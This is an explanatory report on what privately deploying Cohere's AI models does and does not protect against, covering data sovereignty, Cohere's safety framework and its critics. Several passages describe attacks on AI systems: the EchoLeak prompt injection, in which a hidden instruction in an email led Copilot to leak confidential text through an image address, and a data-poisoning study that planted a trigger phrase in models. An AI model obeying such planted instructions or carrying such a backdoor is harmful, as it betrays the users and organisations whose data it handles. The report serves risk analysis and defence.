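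Data residency is the easiest requirement to meet, but it doesn't put data beyond foreign law. Aidid described data sovereignty as exclusive legal control over data, and named the CLOUD Act, an American law, as an obstacle. In Aidid's simplified account, US federal investigators can use a legal process to obtain data hosted in the United States or routed through it.

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after Microsoft had fought a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The act requires a cloud or communications provider under US jurisdiction to comply with a valid order for data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data are in another country. A Canadian department that uses a model hosted by an American cloud company in Montréal meets a requirement to keep data in Canada, but a US court could still order that company to hand over what it holds.

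A VPC on the same company's machines is safer if the department encrypts its stored files and keeps the only keys, because the cloud company could then hand over only encrypted files. But the model has to work on readable text, so some exposure remains while it is running. Kacsmar told the conference that researchers are working on ways to compute with encrypted data but can't yet do so for every use.

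Choosing a Canadian vendor isn't enough either. Cohere has an office in San Francisco, so a US court might well have jurisdiction over it and could demand logs from its API. Private deployment offers much better protection here than a Canadian address or supplier, because if the department runs the model on its own machines, neither Cohere nor a cloud company has any prompts or answers to hand over.

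Even that protection has limits for a bank, because a court can order the bank itself to produce records. In 1982 a US appeals court upheld penalties against the Bank of Nova Scotia for failing to produce records held in the Bahamas after its Miami office received a subpoena for them. RBC and TD both have large American businesses, so a US court could order them to produce a loan file even if they kept it on their own servers in Toronto to stop a supplier from disclosing it.

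Foreign governments can also cut off access to a model. In June 2026 the US government moved to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos. Gomez, rather than Kon, has made this risk central to Cohere's case. He told Nolan that renting AI is a national security risk and that a country needs to "fully control it". If a customer runs Cohere's model on disconnected machines, a foreign order to Cohere could not switch it off.

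Even Canada is still far from full control. Cohere depends on American chips, and Nolan cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States and China together have 90% of the world's computing power. Trinh (2026) reported in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* that Cohere has more than 60 investors, some of them foreign. Gomez accepts that most countries cannot own every part of the system and wants democracies to share the work through alliances, with each backing a few "champions". He also warns against any single point of failure, a risk Canada takes on if all its departments come to rely on Cohere.

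## Which AI risks does private deployment reduce, and which does it leave?

Private deployment reduces the risk that a vendor will expose a customer's data, and the risk that the customer will lose service because the vendor has an outage or cuts it off. It leaves the risks from the model's answers and from the people who use the model, and it makes some misuse harder to catch.

### Cohere's own list of harms

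Cohere published its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* in February 2025, while Kon was president. It doesn't list Kon as an author, so it is evidence of the company's policy, not of Kon's views. Cohere promised to update the framework, but there appears to be no later version. In December 2026, Cohere still described version 1.0 on its website as the first published version.

According to Cohere, businesses consider a language model "safe for use" when it is both safe, meaning its outputs do no harm, and secure, meaning nobody can breach its systems or data. Private deployment helps a lot with security but does very little to prevent harmful outputs.

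The framework includes four examples of harm, each rated for how likely and how severe it would be in a business. Cohere describes the ratings as illustrative and gives no numbers for them.

| Harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising résumés for hiring managers, with the data in a VPC | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data on on-premises servers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
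| Child sexual abuse material | A user asks a writing assistant for such stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | A user asks for code that would help spread malware | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates the two accidental harms in the table, discrimination and insecure code, as likelier than the two that require a malicious user. Private deployment does not prevent these likelier harms, because in both examples the data is already inside systems the customer controls.

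### A biased summary in a private cloud

Suppose an insurer keeps 400 job applications in its VPC and asks a Command model for a five-line summary of each. A hiring manager reads the summaries and picks 20 people to interview. Two applicants, a man and a woman, have the same qualifications, and each took a year off work. The model's summary of his résumé starts with his promotions, while its summary of hers starts with her year off, and the manager invites only the man.

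No résumé has left the insurer's systems, but the woman has lost a chance at the job because of a summary she will never see. The manager is unlikely to notice the bias, because each summary is accurate on its own and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them. Cohere gives another example of bias, in which a model might refuse to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones.

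Cohere warns that such discrimination can harm whole groups when it happens at scale. If 50 employers use the same model, an applicant could lose out at all of them. A vendor that kept and studied its API logs might detect the pattern across customers, but with private deployment, each employer sees only its own applicants.

The insurer can test for bias by giving the model pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name or sex. Private deployment lets it base the test on real applications without sending them to anyone, but the insurer still has to choose to run the test. Kon claims that AI is less biased than people in lending, but even if he is right, the insurer can't tell from that how its own model treats its applicants.

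The same is true of false statements. Scotiabank's account of an event for business leaders quotes Jonathan Rosenbluth, then Cohere's director of product strategy, on the company's remedy, which is to have the model cite the documents it retrieves so that people can check its answers. As with the hospital's discharge notes, this works only if someone does the checking.

### Vendor risks and insider risks

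An API vendor may hold logs from thousands of customers, so one break-in or careless employee could expose many companies' data. Private deployment removes that shared target, but each customer then has to protect its own systems. This is probably an improvement for a large bank with a good security team, but may not be for a small firm.

A bank with its own copy of the model can also keep working if the vendor's servers fail, but its engineers have to fix the bank's own servers when those fail.

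Private deployment does little to prevent misuse by the customer's own staff. An employee with permission to search the loan archive can look up a neighbour's debts wherever the model runs. The customer may also have set its permissions too loosely. Suppose someone saved a spreadsheet of salaries years ago in a folder open to all staff, and nobody found it until the company installed a search assistant. The assistant correctly follows the folder's permissions, so it will tell any employee who asks what their manager earns.

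Private deployment also leaves the risk of prompt injection. In June 2025 Aim Security described a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve that email and follow the instructions to put confidential text into the address of an image. Loading the image would send the text to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

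Running Copilot's model in a VPC would not by itself have closed that route. The malicious email would still have arrived through the company's ordinary mail, and the employee's own computer could still have fetched the image. An air-gapped system would have stopped the text from leaving, but a hidden instruction could still corrupt an answer, for example by making the model describe a failing borrower as financially sound. Cohere lists filters against prompt injection among its protections, but no known filter catches every attack.

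The damage also depends on what the model can do. Cohere's framework lists "excessive agency", or giving a model too much power to act, as a risk after deployment. An assistant that can only summarise loan files may mislead an employee, while one that can also send emails and change records may do harm before an employee reads its output.

### Who watches for misuse?

Where Cohere can see how people use its models, it looks for attempts to produce harmful outputs and revokes the accounts of people who abuse the system. According to the framework, customers who run the models privately or through another company's platform are responsible for their own monitoring, and Cohere is responsible for making sure they understand this.

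Cohere also cannot revoke a copy that runs on disconnected machines, as Gomez told Nolan. This protects the customer from losing service, but if the customer used its copy to write malware, Cohere could only end the contract and withhold updates, and the model would keep running.

A bank has good reasons to watch for employees who might steal from it or leak its files, but it has less reason to look for misuse that would hurt outsiders, and may be less skilled at finding it. If the organisation itself misuses the model, as when a government agency uses it for unlawful surveillance, its own monitoring team is a poor safeguard and the vendor can't see the misuse.

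In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. The group had already succeeded in a few cases, so Anthropic's monitoring was far from perfect. But if the group had been running its own copy of the model, Anthropic would have had no accounts to monitor or ban.

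Some of this loss is avoidable. A vendor could supply a misuse detector that runs beside the private model and alerts only the customer's security team. Prompts would stay on the customer's systems, but the customer would still have to act on the alerts. Private deployment can also delay fixes. When a vendor finds a new way of tricking its model into harmful answers, it can update the API for everyone at once. Private copies remain vulnerable until their owners update them, which may take longest for air-gapped systems.

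### "You don't need to trust us"

In a promotional video from CoreWeave, a cloud company that supplies computing power to Cohere, Gomez and co-founder Phil Blunsom discuss customers' trust in AI. One of them says, "With Cohere, you don't need to trust us." According to the video, the customer controls the model, and Cohere cannot switch it off or see the data passing through it.

This claim is fair for the confidentiality of prompts, at least when the customer controls the network and has checked what the software sends out. It is wrong about the model itself, because the customer did not choose the training data and can't tell just by having the weights whether the model learned something harmful from it.

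Cohere's list of risks includes data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of various sizes respond to a secret trigger phrase. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Still, a customer could run a poisoned model on its own machines for years without discovering the trigger. Isolation would limit the damage by keeping the model from sending data out, but it would not make its answers reliable.

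Customers also rely on the software that comes with the weights. CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes a serious flaw in an open-source Cohere tool meant to run untrusted code in isolation. The flaw let that code escape and run commands with full privileges inside the surrounding container, from which it might reach databases on the same network.

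The centre notified Cohere in February 2026 and published its warning in April. Cohere issued a fix and then retired the tool, so it will get no further patches. The notice doesn't connect Terrarium with Cohere's private deployments or report any data theft. But it shows why a customer needs to trust a supplier to write sound code, fix mistakes and say when support will end.

Cohere hires independent testers to attack its containers and models before significant releases, and it supplies updated containers when customers find weaknesses. Customers can also run their own tests. They still have to trust Cohere's software, but these measures give them good reasons to.

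### Present harms or catastrophic capabilities?

Some AI developers set capability thresholds in advance. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon unless specified protections are in place. Cohere's framework sets no such thresholds. When announcing the framework, Cohere (2025) wrote, "We are not focused on speculative risks."

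Cohere accepts that future risks deserve attention, but argues that research on them is immature and often lacks a clear account of how a capability would lead to real harm. It objects that research on biological weapons covers access to information but neglects the other steps an attacker would need to take. It also says researchers haven't systematically compared language models with other sources of information, such as the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", including bias, insecure code and break-ins.

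This is reasonable, because Cohere's customers are much more likely to get a biased summary than to have an employee use a model to build a weapon, and a company can check whether it has reduced bias. A threshold that nobody knows how to measure may have no effect on what a company releases.

Cohere instead uses a test of "no significant regressions", which it calls its "bright line". The company launches a model when its evaluations find that the model is not significantly worse than earlier versions. The chief executive has delegated the final decision to the chief scientist. The test applies to every significant release, and engineers can run it with existing benchmarks. Cohere names BOLD, which looks for bias in the text a model writes, as one of them.

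The test compares a model only with its predecessors, so if the old model discriminated against some applicants, a new one that discriminates equally will pass. Small declines could also add up over several versions without any single one being significant. A new model that was much better at attacking computer systems, but had the same bias scores, would also pass unless Cohere tested it for that skill and treated the improvement as a danger.

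*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8%, while the median was 18% and the top score was Anthropic's 34%. The reviewers, from the non-profit SaferAI, found no risk thresholds in Cohere's framework and no statement of how much risk it would accept. They gave it 0% for monitoring dangerous capabilities, but the highest score of the twelve for explaining how it prioritizes risks.

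The 8% score measures the document, not the safety of Cohere's products, because the reviewers did not examine internal practice. Their criteria also assume that a company should prepare for catastrophic risks, so a company that rejects this priority will score badly. The reviewers also criticize Cohere for not saying what evidence would change its mind, and this criticism holds even for readers who share Cohere's doubts.

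Cohere published the framework partly to meet commitments it made at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Companies there agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Cohere kept the promise to publish a framework, but its rule against regressions is hard to count as such a threshold because it sets no absolute level of risk.

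Cohere's record on other voluntary commitments is mixed. Rosenbluth told the Scotiabank audience that Cohere was the only company to have signed both the US government's voluntary AI commitments and Canada's voluntary code. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later checked compliance with the US commitments. It credited Cohere for joining a public exercise in which outsiders tried to make models misbehave. It marked Cohere down because its published evaluations covered toxicity and bias but not severe risks such as weapons and child safety. That judgment relied on a 2024 Cohere document, and the later framework says that Cohere tests for child abuse material.

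### What has happened since the framework

Evidence on dangerous capabilities has improved since February 2025. In April 2025, the *Virology Capabilities Test*, by Götting and colleagues, tested models and expert virologists on practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model got 44% right, while the experts, who could use the internet, averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties. These results partly address Cohere's complaint about missing comparisons, but not the one about neglected steps, because someone who can fix a laboratory procedure still needs materials, equipment and practice to make a weapon.

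Evidence on hacking is stronger, and some of it now comes from AISLE, a Czech company whose AI finds and helps repair software flaws. Cohere announced plans to buy AISLE in October 2026. In its first year of public operation, AISLE found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in over 100 software projects. They included all 12 flaws disclosed in the January security release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Each project's maintainers review such findings independently, so these are measured results.

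An attacker could use the same skill to find flaws and exploit them. Cohere acknowledges in the announcement that AI is changing the threats organisations face as well as their defences. AISLE combines models with specialised software and human expertise, so its results don't show that a Command model could do this alone. But they make it hard to argue that hacking ability is too speculative to measure. The framework lists malware as a harm but sets no level of skill at which Cohere would add protections.

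Cohere replies that malicious use is unlikely in businesses because employers typically control how staff use company systems. It says the same model would have a different risk profile in a public chatbot. This is reasonable for a bank's internal assistant, where the bank can identify every user, and anyone who misuses the assistant could lose their access or their job.

The argument is much less convincing for models that anyone can download. Cohere describes Command A+ as its most powerful language model yet and offers it as open source. Openflows' *Cohere Releases Powerful Open-Source Model as Secure Alternative* dates the release to May 2026. Cohere has also released an open-source coding model, which it advertises in *North Mini Code* as needing little hardware. A person who runs either model at home has no employer watching, and Cohere can't revoke their copy. The framework's low ratings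 for misuse apply to businesses, and Cohere has not published a new version that covers open release.

Cohere has done more about security. Second Front (2026) announced in May that Cohere had obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, the US government's approval for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. The approval lets federal agencies use Cohere's models through Second Front's platform, but it does not cover a copy that a bank runs in its own data centre.

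On 12 November 2026 Cohere named Jaya Baloo, a co-founder of AISLE, as its first chief information security officer. Cohere had called itself "security-first" since at least the February 2025 framework, though other staff presumably led its security work under different titles. It completed its purchase of AISLE on 13 November. Of AISLE's other two founders, Ondrej Vlcek will run a new cybersecurity business, and Stanislav Fort will lead research on AI security and join the teams that train Cohere's models.

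AISLE brings a team of 50 to Cohere, and its Prague office will become Cohere's centre for AI cybersecurity, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). Cohere bought the code review company Cubic at the same time, partly to help its own engineers find flaws before software reaches customers.

The AISLE deal could eventually help with the monitoring that customers must do under private deployment. Cohere said in October that it expected AISLE's technology to improve threat detection and the monitoring of AI agents, including on air-gapped systems, but it gave no date.
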